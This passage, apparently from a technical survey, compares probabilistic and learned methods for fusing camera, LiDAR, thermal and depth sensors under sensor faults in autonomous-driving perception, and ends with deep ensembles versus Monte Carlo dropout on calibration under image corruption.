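The table applies three rules to invented outputs from detectors A and B, with a prior of 0.5.

| Situation | A | B | Average | Product | Noisy-or |
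|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present, both sensors working | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Pedestrian present, A delivers nothing | none | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Pedestrian present, A corrupted | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| No pedestrian, A corrupted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

With the product, losing detector A does much less harm than keeping it with a corrupted input. The result is 0.80 without A and 0.31 with its false 0.1, so a car that brakes above 0.5 would brake without A and drive on with it. Noisy-or protects against missing a pedestrian this way because its result is never lower than its highest input. For the same reason, one faulty detector is enough to make the car brake for an object that does not exist, and the working detector's 0.1 can do almost nothing to prevent it.

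Averaging lets a bad input cancel a good one. In simulated drives by Tao and colleagues, equal-weight fusion of a faulty camera with a clean LiDAR scored 14.7, slightly worse than the 18.4 for the faulty camera alone. Scores varied by about 6 points between runs, so the difference may be chance, but adding the clean LiDAR brought no visible benefit.

The noisy-or values in the table are for a detector with one class. Tian and colleagues apply the formula to every class and then rescale the results to add to 1. With two classes, "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian", 0.94, 0.82 and 0.91 become 0.68, 0.47 and 0.50. The false alarm becomes a tie, but the pedestrian that only B detected falls just below 0.5.

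With more classes, noisy-or favours whichever network is most confident. Suppose a depth network gives one pixel a probability of 0.70 for road and 0.25 for pavement, while a camera network in poor light gives 0.15 for road and 0.45 for pavement. Multiplication picks pavement (0.113 against 0.105), the class on which the networks agree most. Noisy-or picks road (0.75 against 0.59) because the depth network gives it a high probability. This is the right choice if the camera is the damaged sensor, but noisy-or would also follow the depth network if the depth sensor were damaged and its network stayed confident.

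### ProbEn with colour and thermal cameras

Chen and colleagues combined colour cameras with thermal cameras, which record heat and so work in the dark. They used a separate Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, for each camera type. For pedestrian detection, they used KAIST, a dataset recorded through a beam splitter so that both cameras have the same view. It has 7,601 image pairs for training and 2,252 for testing. The score is the percentage of pedestrians missed, averaged over nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image.

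| Method | Day | Night | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera alone | 14.56 | 27.42 | 18.67 |
| Thermal camera alone | 24.59 | 7.76 | 18.99 |
| One network fusing internal features | 17.55 | 9.30 | 14.48 |
| Average of the two scores | 21.68 | 15.16 | 19.53 |
| Higher of the two scores | 13.25 | 6.42 | 10.78 |
| Product rule | 10.21 | 5.45 | 8.62 |

Averaging did worse overall than either camera alone. Chen and colleagues explain this with an example of two people in one scene. Both detectors find the first person, with scores of 0.80 and 0.70, but only the colour detector finds the second, with 0.85. Averaging gives the first person 0.75 and ranks them below the second, whereas the product rule gives them 0.90 and ranks them above. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead of the probabilities reduced the miss rate only to 16.28, even though it differs from the product rule just by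 a factor of one half. Halving doesn't change the ranking when every object has two detections, but it lowers objects with two detections relative to objects with one. The product rule can also lower a score, as in one scene where both detectors reported statues as pedestrians and at least one of the two scores was low.

Darkness naturally degrades a colour camera's images, and the product rule worked well in this case. Its miss rate at night was 5.45%, compared with 7.76% for the thermal camera alone, so the dark colour images helped a little. But the training data included night images, so the colour detector could learn to make less confident predictions on them. Chen and colleagues did not inject any sensor faults, so their results do not show what happens when a camera produces a kind of image that was absent from its detector's training data.

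They use the missing-sensor formula when both cameras work but only one detector reports an object. This makes sense at night, when the colour detector often finds nothing because it is dark. In daylight, though, the lack of a colour detection is evidence that nobody is there, and the formula leaves this evidence out. As a result, the output can jump when a weak colour detection disappears. If the thermal detector gives 0.8, a colour detection at 0.1 lowers the output to 0.31, but with no colour detection it stays at 0.8.

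The second dataset was FLIR, with labelled people, bicycles and cars. Its colour and thermal images are misaligned and only the thermal images have labels, so Chen and colleagues could not train a colour-only detector. They combined a thermal detector with two networks that each take both kinds of image. Average precision reached 83.76%, compared with 80.53% for the best single network and 74.60% for the best earlier method. About half of the gain over earlier work came from their stronger thermal detector, which scored 79.24% alone. The choice of rule mattered much less on FLIR than on KAIST, with taking the highest score giving 83.31% and averaging giving 83.03%. All three networks depend on the thermal camera, so this ensemble would offer little protection if that camera failed.

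### UNO and unfamiliar faults

Tian and colleagues did test unfamiliar faults, though only in AirSim, a photorealistic simulator. Their task was semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as road or car to every pixel. One network received colour images and another depth images, in which each pixel holds a distance. The 6,857 training images contained either no fog or fog at half strength. The 359 test images added ten conditions absent from training. Seven affected the colour images: full-strength fog, frost, snow, motion blur, changed brightness, blackout and impulse noise (random extreme pixels). Three kinds of noise affected the depth images.

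Before combining the networks, UNO measures how unusual each network's uncertainty is. It averages the uncertainty over the whole image and compares it with the mean μ and standard deviation σ from training:

δ = μ / [ μ + max(0, uncertainty now − μ − σ) ]

On normal images δ is 1, and it falls towards 0 as the uncertainty rises. UNO multiplies the network's raw class scores by δ before converting them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities more equal. For example, with μ = 0.20, σ = 0.05 and a current uncertainty of 0.65, δ is one third, and in a two-class problem a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.68. At δ = 0 every class gets the same probability, so the network no longer affects which class is chosen.

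Softening changes the false-alarm case in the earlier table. If it reduces the faulty detector's 0.9 to 0.68 and the working detector still gives 0.1, UNO's rescaled result falls from 0.50 to 0.43, so "no pedestrian" becomes the more likely answer. The unscaled noisy-or falls only from 0.91 to 0.71. The product improves most, falling from 0.50 to 0.19.

No single uncertainty measure reacted to every fault. The epistemic uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout reacted strongly to motion blur on the colour images (δ = 0.13) but not at all to impulse noise (δ = 1.00). TempNet, a small additional network that learns where the main network's confidence should be lower, did the opposite, with a δ of 1.00 for motion blur and 0.05 for impulse noise. UNO therefore calculates δ from several measures and uses the lowest. The final version combines TempNet with the entropy of the network's output, which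 measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. It omits Monte Carlo dropout, which gave no better results despite the extra computation.

The table gives the mean intersection over union, in percent. For each class, this score is the number of pixels the system correctly assigns to the class, divided by the number that belong to it in the output, the true labels or both. Higher scores are better. The last column is calculated from the scores for the ten unfamiliar conditions.

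| Method | No fault | Colour blackout | Depth Gaussian noise | Depth impulse noise | All unfamiliar faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 84.3 | 61.8 | 50.5 | 40.7 | 65.4 |
| Noisy-or, no softening | 82.6 | 70.8 | 63.7 | 47.5 | 69.6 |
| FuseNet (learned fusion) | 85.4 | 49.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 48.4 |
| SSMA (learned fusion) | 87.4 | 33.0 | 51.1 | 42.9 | 58.0 |
| UNO | 82.6 | 79.7 | 77.6 | 64.8 | 77.8 |
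| UNO++ (UNO plus SSMA) | 86.7 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 62.0 | 79.0 |

The two learned fusion networks were better than UNO on clean images but much worse on most unfamiliar faults. When the colour image went black, SSMA lost more than half its score even though the depth images were perfect. UNO++ treats SSMA as a third network and gives it the lower δ of the two sensors, so SSMA contributes fully on clean data and little when either sensor is damaged.

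Replacing multiplication with noisy-or raised the average for unfamiliar faults by 4.2 points, and softening added another 8.2, about twice as much. Tian and colleagues did not test softening by δ with multiplication, although the example above suggests that this could work well. Ordinary temperature scaling, which softens outputs by a fixed amount whatever the input, made almost no difference with either formula, so the amount of softening has to depend on the fault.

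UNO did worst on impulse noise in the depth images, where the uncertainty measures also reacted least. Entropy and both dropout measures gave a δ of 1.00, and TempNet gave 0.75. UNO can reduce the influence of a fault only if the fault raises at least one of its measures.

Averaging over the whole image is another weakness. If mud covers 5% of the lens and triples the uncertainty there, the average rises by only 10%. If that rise is less than one standard deviation across the training images, δ stays at 1 and the muddy region keeps its full influence. The tests also damaged only one sensor at a time. In the full-strength fog condition, the depth images stayed clean, whereas real fog would affect both sensors.

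### When both detectors make the same mistake

When detectors share errors, the product rule is overconfident because it counts the same evidence several times. In the extreme case, three identical detectors that each give a probability of 0.8 hold no more information than one, but the product rule gives 0.98.

Partial overlap is more realistic. Suppose each detector responds to 90% of pedestrians and to 10% of places with no pedestrian, and the two cases are equally common. If the errors are independent, both detectors respond to 81% of pedestrians and 1% of places with no pedestrian, so the product rule correctly gives a probability of 0.99 when both respond. Now suppose that half of each detector's false alarms come from objects, such as statues, that trigger both detectors. Each detector is as accurate as before, but both now respond to 5.3% of places with no pedestrian. The correct probability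 falls to 0.94, while the product rule still gives 0.99, so a joint detection is wrong about 6% of the time, five times as often as the rule implies.

Tian and colleagues argue that their networks satisfy noisy-or's independence conditions because each is complete and can work without the other. But networks that can run separately may still make the same mistakes, for instance because they learned from the same scenes.

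On KAIST, overlapping evidence did not hurt the product rule. Chen and colleagues added a third network that receives the colour and thermal images together, so its errors can hardly be independent of the other two networks' errors. The miss rate fell from 8.50% to 7.66%, with box positions averaged as well, although they caution that such gains may not be statistically significant. The result does not show that the probabilities were right. Miss rate, like average precision, depends only on the order of the scores, so an ensemble could report 0.99 for every detection that should get 0.94 and score no worse on either metric. That error would affect a planner that uses the probability to decide whether to brake.

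Learned weights could reduce the double counting by giving less weight to detectors that repeat each other. Chen and colleagues tried this with logistic regression. They describe it as a slight improvement, but in their table it does slightly worse than the plain product, at 9.08% against 8.62%. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, covers conservative fusion strategies for cases where nobody knows how strongly the errors are correlated. A simple example is to average the logarithms of the odds. If identical detectors all give 0.8, the combined probability stays at 0.8 no matter how many there are. But when the sensors are independent, averaging also leaves out the added confidence that their agreement justifies.

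### Newer tests, and faults absent from training

In October 2026, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues, in *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, applied the product rule to existing camera and LiDAR detectors without retraining them. For each detector, they measured how often each confidence score occurs with and without a pedestrian. The product rule multiplies the ratios of these frequencies. A small network adjusts both sensors' ratios to the local conditions, using the part of the camera image around a possible pedestrian. In poor conditions, it should move a ratio towards 1, which reduces that sensor's effect on the result. On driving scenes from the KITTI dataset with artificial fog, the method achieved an average precision of 56% across fog levels, a relative gain of 14% over fusion without the adjustment.

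The adjustment networks have to learn from labelled examples how each sensor degrades, so the result is little evidence of how they handle faults missing from those examples. The LiDAR adjustment also depends on the camera image, so mud on the lens could distort the weight given to a working LiDAR. The plain product rule does not have this route to common-cause failure.

Other groups have developed test methods that would suit UNO and ProbEn. *Benchmarking Multi-modal Semantic Segmentation under Sensor Failures* (2025) tests missing and noisy sensors separately, and adds an intermediate case where a quarter, half or three quarters of a sensor's data is set to zero. *Shifting Focus by Reliability* (2026) uses KAIST and an aligned version of FLIR, the datasets used for ProbEn, and simulates colour and thermal faults, including some not seen in training. Its method adjusts learned fusion, so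 it does not test the product rule.

The choice of rule can affect calibration far more than accuracy. *Evidential Deep Learning for Multi-Modal Anti-UAV Detection* (2026) compared averaging with Dempster–Shafer fusion for detecting drones. Dempster–Shafer fusion allows part of the belief from each sensor to go to "don't know". On degraded inputs, accuracy was 97.2% for averaging and 97.5% for Dempster–Shafer, no detectable difference, but the expected calibration error was 0.254 for averaging and 0.091 for Dempster–Shafer. A version with an added gate to suppress bad sensors was only 91.8% accurate on degraded inputs. It also lost accuracy on clean inputs, because the gate sometimes suppressed healthy sensors.

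The clearest recent test of a product rule on faults not seen in training comes from medicine. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) combines hospital data such as X-rays, heart recordings (ECGs) and laboratory values. A network for each source outputs a bell curve. The method weights each curve by a learned reliability between 0 and 1, then multiplies the curves together. It leaves out missing sources, as ProbEn does. Training included missing sources but never corrupted ones.

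The score was the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. For predicting death within 48 hours, the method scored 0.798 with sources missing, compared with 0.783 for Flex-MoE, a learned system that routes data between expert networks. With corrupted sources, Flex-MoE scored higher, at 0.859 to the method's 0.856, but that difference is small compared with the variation between training runs.

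The learned reliability changed correctly in response to some faults and wrongly in response to others. In a second task, detecting an enlarged heart, the reliability of the laboratory values fell from 0.37 to 0.11 as Palo and colleagues gradually replaced them with random numbers. When they added noise to the ECG, its reliability first fell from 0.45 to 0.36, then rose to 0.51 at the highest noise level. The ECG network's output variance was also lower at that level, so the noisiest ECG had almost twice the weight of a clean one. The score with this ECG was still 0.745, compared with 0.728 with no ECG. The noisy recording therefore still contained useful information, and its best weight was probably between zero and that of a clean ECG.

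## Expert decoders for LiDAR and cameras

Noisy-or and the product rule combine finished detections, so each sensor's detector works alone until the last step. Most detectors that use cameras and LiDAR instead merge features from the two sensors before predicting boxes, so that the LiDAR's precise distances and the camera's colours and textures can complement each other. However, bad data from one sensor can then corrupt the merged features even when the other sensor is working well.

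Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*, tried to avoid this with three decoders, the parts of a detector that turn features into bounding boxes. One decoder uses camera features, one uses LiDAR features and one uses both. Their system, MoME (Mixture of Multi-modal Experts), picks one decoder for each possible object. A simpler alternative is to train a single network with sensor dropout.

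### How one sensor contaminates the other

Suppose one fused feature represents the distance to a car, and the network has learned to compute it as 0.3 times the camera's value plus 0.7 times the LiDAR's. With the car at 20 metres and both sensors working, the feature is 20. If the LiDAR stops and the software fills its input with zeros, the feature falls to 6. Later layers receive only this value, which two working sensors would also produce for a car at 6 metres. A real network has hundreds of features per location, so some of the camera's information survives, but a network trained only on complete data has not learned to use that information without the LiDAR.

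Many newer detectors fuse LiDAR and camera features with attention, which averages the features using weights that sum to 1. Any weight on useless LiDAR features therefore leaves less for the camera features.

When Park and colleagues removed all LiDAR points from the test data, BEVFusion, a widely used detector, scored 0.2% mAP even though all six cameras were working. DETR3D, an older detector that uses only cameras, scored 34.9%. BEVFusion still scored 58.8% when it lost the cameras instead. Fusion detectors rely on LiDAR to locate objects, and some cannot propose candidate objects without it.

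### An object query's route through MoME

MoME starts each frame with a fixed set of object queries. Each query is a list of numbers tied to a point in space, which a decoder turns into either a box and a class or a "no object" result. One network extracts features from the six camera images, and another arranges the LiDAR features on a top-down grid with cells 60 centimetres wide.

A small network called the router chooses which decoder processes each query. The software first projects the query's point onto the LiDAR grid and into the camera image that covers it. The router then examines a window around each projected point, 5 by 5 cells in the LiDAR grid (3 by 3 metres) and 15 by 15 cells in the camera features. It outputs a probability for each of the three decoders, and only the decoder with the highest probability processes the query. For example, if a fault limits the LiDAR to the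 120 degrees in front of the car, a query behind the car might get 0.03 for the LiDAR decoder, 0.90 for the camera decoder and 0.07 for the combined one, so it goes to the camera decoder. A query in front of the car can go to the combined decoder in the same frame.

Park and colleagues first trained the decoders for 20 epochs (passes through the data) with both sensors working. They then froze the decoders and trained only the router for two more epochs, removing the camera data a third of the time and the LiDAR data another third. The training label for every query was the camera decoder when LiDAR was missing, the LiDAR decoder when the cameras were missing, and otherwise the combined decoder. The router therefore learned to recognise a missing sensor, but not which decoder gives the more accurate box, because the labels never depended on the boxes.

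### Scores under each fault

The main tests were nuScenes-R, a version of nuScenes with simulated faults, and a test with fewer LiDAR beams. The closest competitor was CMT (Cross Modal Transformer), a 2023 detector that has a single decoder and was trained with sensor dropout. All values are mAP in percent.

| Condition | BEVFusion | CMT | MoME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 68.5 | 70.3 | 71.2 |
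| No LiDAR | 0.2 | 38.3 | 42.5 |
| LiDAR covers only 120 degrees | 22.0 | 43.9 | 50.6 |
| LiDAR has 4 of 32 beams | 46.4 | 54.9 | 55.0 |
| Half of the objects have no LiDAR points | 63.2 | 66.7 | 67.0 |
| No camera images | 58.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Mud on camera images | 64.8 | 65.0 | 65.6 |

MoME's lead over CMT is largest when the LiDAR is missing or covers only part of the surroundings. In three of the other four fault conditions, the lead is smaller than the 0.9 points on clean data. In the mud condition, SparseFusion, a detector with no special protection against faults, scored 67.2%, higher than both. Park and colleagues don't report how much results vary between training runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be due to chance.

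The router's choices explain much of this pattern. On clean data, it sent 94% of queries to the combined decoder and 6% to the camera decoder. Without cameras, it sent all queries to the LiDAR decoder, and without LiDAR, it sent 92% to the camera decoder. With LiDAR limited to 120 degrees, it sent 62% to the camera decoder and 38% to the combined decoder, which is close to the third of the full circle that LiDAR still covered.

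Bad weather hardly changed the router's choices. It sent 99% of queries to the combined decoder in artificial fog, and it made the same choices in artificial sun glare as on clean data. MoME still led CMT by 1.6 points in both conditions, but this lead cannot come from routing around the damaged sensor. On the real night recordings in nuScenes, the router again sent 99% of queries to the combined decoder. MoME scored 43.0% on these recordings, compared with 42.8% for CMT and 45.1% for GraphBEV, another single network.

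### What the router adds

Park and colleagues also built MoME up one part at a time. The third column is an average across the six faults in the table above, calculated from their figures.

| Version | Clean mAP | Average mAP under faults | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| One decoder, as in CMT | 70.3 | 55.1 | 270 ms |
| Three decoders, most confident output wins | 33.4 | about 38 | 310 ms |
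| Three decoders, router examines the whole scene | 71.0 | 52.6 | 274 ms |
| Three decoders, router examines local windows | 71.2 | 57.4 | 274 ms |

Three decoders without a router performed worse than one. Their confidence scores are not on a common scale, so a poor box from one decoder can outscore a better box from another, much as the network with the lowest variance could be the wrong one in Lee and colleagues' car. Accuracy on clean data more than doubled when a router selected the decoder.

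Even so, a router that processed the whole scene did worse under faults than the single decoder. The shortfall came from the limited LiDAR field of view, where it scored 25.7%, compared with 43.9% for CMT. Local windows raised that score to 50.6% but added at most 1.5 points for any other fault, so nearly nine tenths of their average benefit came from this condition.

Because each query passes through only one decoder, the extra decoders add only 4 milliseconds per frame. Processing a frame still takes 274 milliseconds in total, so a car on a motorway at 30 metres per second travels about 8 metres before the next result.

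### A scene-level estimate and a true ensemble

The local windows give the router no direct measure of conditions across the whole scene. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, September 2026) adds one. Its detector also has camera, LiDAR and combined decoders, and a small network summarises all the features of a frame in one list of numbers. This summary is trained to match a text description of the scene's weather and time of day, but the system needs no text on the road. The router combines the summary with the local evidence around each query to pick one decoder, as in MoME.

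On clean nuScenes data, the summary raised mAP from 70.8% to 71.1%. Without the text descriptions to guide it, the summary instead lowered mAP to 69.6%. The developers ran these comparisons only on clean data, so it is unclear whether the summary helps when a sensor is degraded. The summary is also a shared weakness, because an error in it affects the routing of every query in the frame.

SARFusion scored 69.2% in artificial fog, and Zhao and colleagues report 61.4% for CMT, a lead of 7.8 points. However, Park and colleagues measured 66.3% for CMT in fog, which would reduce the lead to 2.9 points. The SARFusion comparison lists 66.3% for CMT in strong sunlight and lists Park's snow figure of 62.6% under rain, so one of the two papers may have mixed up its columns. The SARFusion paper also claims the best results under sensor failure, but it gives scores only for weather and light. For failures,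 it shows only that most queries move to the working sensor's decoder.

MEFormer, which Cha, Joo and colleagues introduced in 2024, decodes the camera features, the LiDAR features and their combination in parallel, then merges the predicted boxes, taking into account how close together they are. If the camera and LiDAR decoders both place a pedestrian at the same spot, the merge can use that agreement. MoME can't, because it routes each query to only one decoder.

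### In what sense the experts are an ensemble

MoME's camera and LiDAR decoders resemble a per-sensor ensemble, and the combined decoder is an additional member that depends on both sensors. The design is a mixture of experts because a router decides which member handles each input. Unlike a deep ensemble, it does not combine its members' outputs by voting or averaging.

The three decoders are also not fully separate. The camera decoder and the combined decoder use features from the same camera network, so an error in that network reaches both. Park and colleagues write that the decoders have "shared weights". If this means that all three use the same weights, MoME is a single decoder that can run on three different inputs. That would still protect a query from a bad sensor, but not from a mistake in the decoder itself.

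Each of these systems has one trained set of weights rather than a posterior over weights, and the choice between decoders does not measure how plausible other weights would be. The router's three probabilities cannot replace a posterior. A value of 0.90 for the camera decoder means that the features resemble those from training frames without LiDAR, but the camera's box may still be wrong. Because each query goes through only one decoder, disagreement between decoders cannot be measured either. The tests of MoME and SARFusion report mAP and NDS but not expected calibration error or negative log-likelihood, so they do not show how far a planner should trust a reported confidence of 0.8.

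### One network trained with missing sensors

In *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (2017), Liu, Siravuru and colleagues trained driving policies by trial and error in a racing simulator. They randomly removed whole sensors' data during training, which they called "sensor dropout", so that a policy would not come to depend on one sensor. The method needs no router or additional decoder, but one set of weights must work well with every combination of sensors, and the network still combines whatever data it receives.

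*MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, February 2026) reports that a single network trained with a sensor dropout rate of 0.15 scored 77.9% NDS and 74.9% mAP on nuScenes with both sensors.

| Sensors available | Share of NDS kept | Share of mAP kept |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | 87.9% | 85.2% |
| Cameras only | 79.7% | 67.3% |

NDS makes the loss of LiDAR look much milder than mAP does. The developers did not test a version without sensor dropout, so it is unknown how much of this tolerance is due to it. The network also processes clips of eight frames and has several other protective parts.

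One of these parts weights the sensors by uncertainty. For each patch of ground, the network outputs a gate g between 0 and 1 and a variance for each sensor, then combines camera features C and LiDAR features L as follows:

fused = [ g × C / σ_C² + (1 − g) × L / σ_L² ] / [ g / σ_C² + (1 − g) / σ_L² ]

With g = 0.5, a camera variance of 4 and a LiDAR variance of 1, the camera gets a weight of 0.2 and the LiDAR 0.8. This resembles the inverse-variance averaging that Lee and colleagues considered for steering commands, but no training term compares these variances with actual errors. The only term specifically for them penalises any departure from 1, so they are best understood as learned weights, not calibrated uncertainty. Attention has already passed information between the two sensors' features by this step, so a low LiDAR weight does not remove everything that a bad LiDAR contributed.

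*SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of training with missing sensors. The researchers started from a trained BEVFusion, froze the networks that extract features, and retrained the rest for three epochs. Each training example appeared three times, once with both sensors, once with LiDAR only and once with cameras only. The system averages the features from the two sensors, or passes on one sensor's features unchanged if the other is missing. The researchers compared the resulting system with BEVFusion and with UniBEV, a 2024 network designed for missing sensors. The values are mAP in percent.

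| Sensors available | BEVFusion | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 66.9 | 67.4 | 64.2 |
| LiDAR only | 56.4 | 64.5 | 58.2 |
| Cameras only | 1.1 | 20.0 | 35.0 |

Retraining clearly helped when a sensor was missing, although UniBEV remained much better on cameras alone. Part of the gain may come from averaging the features instead of joining them.

With corrupted data, the benefit nearly disappeared. Essl and colleagues used five kinds of corruption from MultiCorrupt, a 2024 benchmark built on nuScenes, each at three levels of severity: missing LiDAR beams, fog, motion blur, spatial misalignment of the sensors, and temporal misalignment. On average, SB-BEVFusion kept 76.8% of its clean NDS, UniBEV 76.6% and the original BEVFusion 74.9%. In the most severe fog, SB-BEVFusion had an NDS of 35.7% and BEVFusion 34.5%. SB-BEVFusion treats a corrupted sensor as present and includes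 its features in the average at full weight.

### Filling short gaps from memory

A sensor can also fail briefly and recover. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) handles such gaps with an add-on that leaves the existing detector's weights unchanged. The add-on stores each sensor's features from the last six frames. When a sensor delivers nothing, it predicts how that sensor's features have changed since the previous frame and passes the prediction to the detector. A second step improves the predicted features using the other sensor and is meant to give less weight to places where the prediction is uncertain.

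In the tests, each sensor's data disappeared at random and independently in every frame. At a 50% dropout rate, both sensors are missing in a quarter of the frames, where a detector without memory cannot find anything. The table gives mAP in percent, with the add-on's result after the arrow.

| Detector | No gaps | 30% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 43.3 → 50.6 | 27.7 → 31.4 |
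| UniBEV | 64.2 | 48.9 → 56.6 | 35.5 → 46.3 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 42.9 → 58.8 | 27.2 → 44.2 |
| MEFormer | 71.5 | 45.4 → 59.0 | 27.9 → 44.1 |

Most of the gain came from predicting from past frames. For CMT at 50%, this added 13.2 points and the second step added 3.8, of which uncertainty weighting contributed only 1.0. The add-on slowed the detectors from an average of 5.3 frames per second to 4.9.

Random gaps are a mild form of sensor failure because they are short. When half the frames are dropped at random, an outage lasts two frames on average, and only one in 64 lasts longer than the six frames in memory. During a longer outage, the add-on must predict from its own earlier predictions, so errors can build up. The add-on would not help with a muddy lens, because it replaces only missing data.

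### Do the experts beat sensor dropout?

Park's comparison of MoME with CMT is the closest to a matched test, because both were scored on the same data and MoME builds on CMT's architecture. MoME, which uses three decoders and a router, scored 4.2 points higher than CMT without LiDAR, 1.9 higher without cameras and 6.7 higher with a limited LiDAR field of view. These gains favour the expert decoders, but the two models were also trained differently. CMT was trained to detect objects with sensors missing, whereas MoME's decoders were trained only on complete data and its router was then trained for two extra epochs. A stricter test would also train CMT for two extra epochs and repeat both runs several times.

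The tests by Li and colleagues are less favourable to ensembles. MEFormer led CMT by 1.4 points when no data was missing, but by only 0.7 when half was missing. UniBEV, a single network, trailed MEFormer by 7.3 points with complete data but led it by 7.6 with half missing. With the add-on, UniBEV still led by 2.2 points when half of the data was missing.

CMT may have been at a disadvantage there. Li and colleagues used its published weights and measured 0.26% mAP with cameras alone, whereas Park and colleagues measured 38.3%. The published weights may come from training in which the LiDAR was never missing, but neither paper explains the difference. BEVFusion's results without cameras also vary. One version scored 56.2% in Park and colleagues' tests and 63.9% in *CrossRay3D* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Because results for the same named detector can differ this much, we can't tell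 from scores in separate papers whether MoME is better than MambaFusion or SB-BEVFusion.

Another difficulty is that the best results are for faults that the systems met in training.

| System | Faults in training | Faults in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| MoME | Whole sensor missing | Whole sensor missing, partial LiDAR, mud, weather |
| SARFusion | Degraded or missing sensors, exact types not stated | Snow, rain, fog, sunlight |
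| MambaFusion | Whole sensor missing | Whole sensor missing, 20 kinds of corruption |
| SB-BEVFusion | Whole sensor missing | Whole sensor missing, 5 kinds of corruption |
| ModalPatch | None | Short random gaps |

Partial sensor faults can reduce accuracy more than complete ones in systems trained only on complete faults. CMT scored 35.0% when the LiDAR still covered 60 degrees but 38.3% with no LiDAR. MambaFusion scored 46.0% with a restricted LiDAR field of view and about 50% with no LiDAR. MoME's router prevented this loss with the 60-degree field, and MoME scored 44.0%, compared with 42.5% without LiDAR.

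It did not prevent the loss when the LiDAR was sparse everywhere. With only one of the 32 beams remaining, MoME scored 30.5%, 12 points lower than with the LiDAR switched off. The router had probably learned to recognise only an absent LiDAR, and the data from one beam was still enough like a working sensor's that it sent many queries to the combined decoder. A simple check that disconnected the LiDAR when the number of beams fell below some minimum would have done better.

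The obvious remedy is to train on partial faults, as Tao and colleagues did for their driving system, using artificial faults of graded severity. Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, instead trained only on clean data. Their network separates features that both sensors can supply, such as an object's size and position, from features that only one can supply. Three experts, intended for LiDAR faults, camera faults and faults in both, combine these features in different ways, and the network takes a weighted mixture of all three. Ding and colleagues report higher accuracy than recent competing methods on every kind of corruption they tested. Because none of those corruptions appeared in training, the comparison is a fairer test of how a network handles unfamiliar faults than removing a sensor it has already learned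 to do without.

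## Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout compared on shifted road scenes

Switching to another sensor's decoder does not help when only the camera can identify an object and its image is foggy, or when every sensor works but the scene is unlike the training data. In both cases, the vehicle can still run several networks on the same image. This same-input ensemble cannot recover what the fog hides, but it may make fewer mistakes with what remains visible, and its confidence may match its accuracy more closely. It may also be more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, which software can use to raise an alarm. A method can provide any one of these benefits without the others.

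### Graded corruption of ordinary photographs

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, 2019) compared the methods on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in 10 classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They trained networks on clean images and tested them on images distorted in 16 ways, at five strengths each. The deep ensemble had 10 networks, and Monte Carlo dropout ran one network 128 times per image. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the distorted test sets.

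| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, dropout was typically as well calibrated as the ensemble, which did better only under the harder distortions. Temperature scaling, tuned on clean images, helped much less as the distortions grew stronger.

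The ensemble was also the most accurate method on distorted images. On ImageNet, dropout improved calibration but made the predictions slightly worse overall, which is why accuracy and calibration need separate measures. Dropout's median Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, was 0.754, compared with 0.733 for one network and 0.667 for the ensemble (lower is better).

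To test unfamiliar inputs, Ovadia and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the 10 classes. The ensemble's outputs were suitably uncertain, but those from temperature scaling were even more so. In a simpler test with networks trained on handwritten digits, most methods gave confident answers to images of letters.

Calibration got worse for every method as the distortions grew stronger, so uncertainty did not grow as fast as error. A network can become less confident and still be more overconfident than before if its accuracy falls faster than its confidence.

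| Images | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 96% | 1 point |
| Light fog | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Heavy fog | 55% | 82% | 27 points |

In heavy fog, the true error rate rises from 5% to 45%, but the network's estimate of it rises only from 4% to 18%. That increase may be enough to recognise foggy images, but a planner that accepts any result with at least 80% confidence would still accept a typical result there.

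Real networks behave similarly. In the CIFAR-10 tests in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), a single network's accuracy fell from 94.1% on clean images to 55.8% at the strongest distortion, while its ECE rose from 0.034 to 0.323. If almost all of that calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence fell only from about 97% to 88%. Deep ensembles again had the best accuracy and calibration, and were best at separating familiar from unfamiliar images. Monte Carlo dropout improved on a single network by less than deep ensembles did.

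### From synthetic streets to real ones

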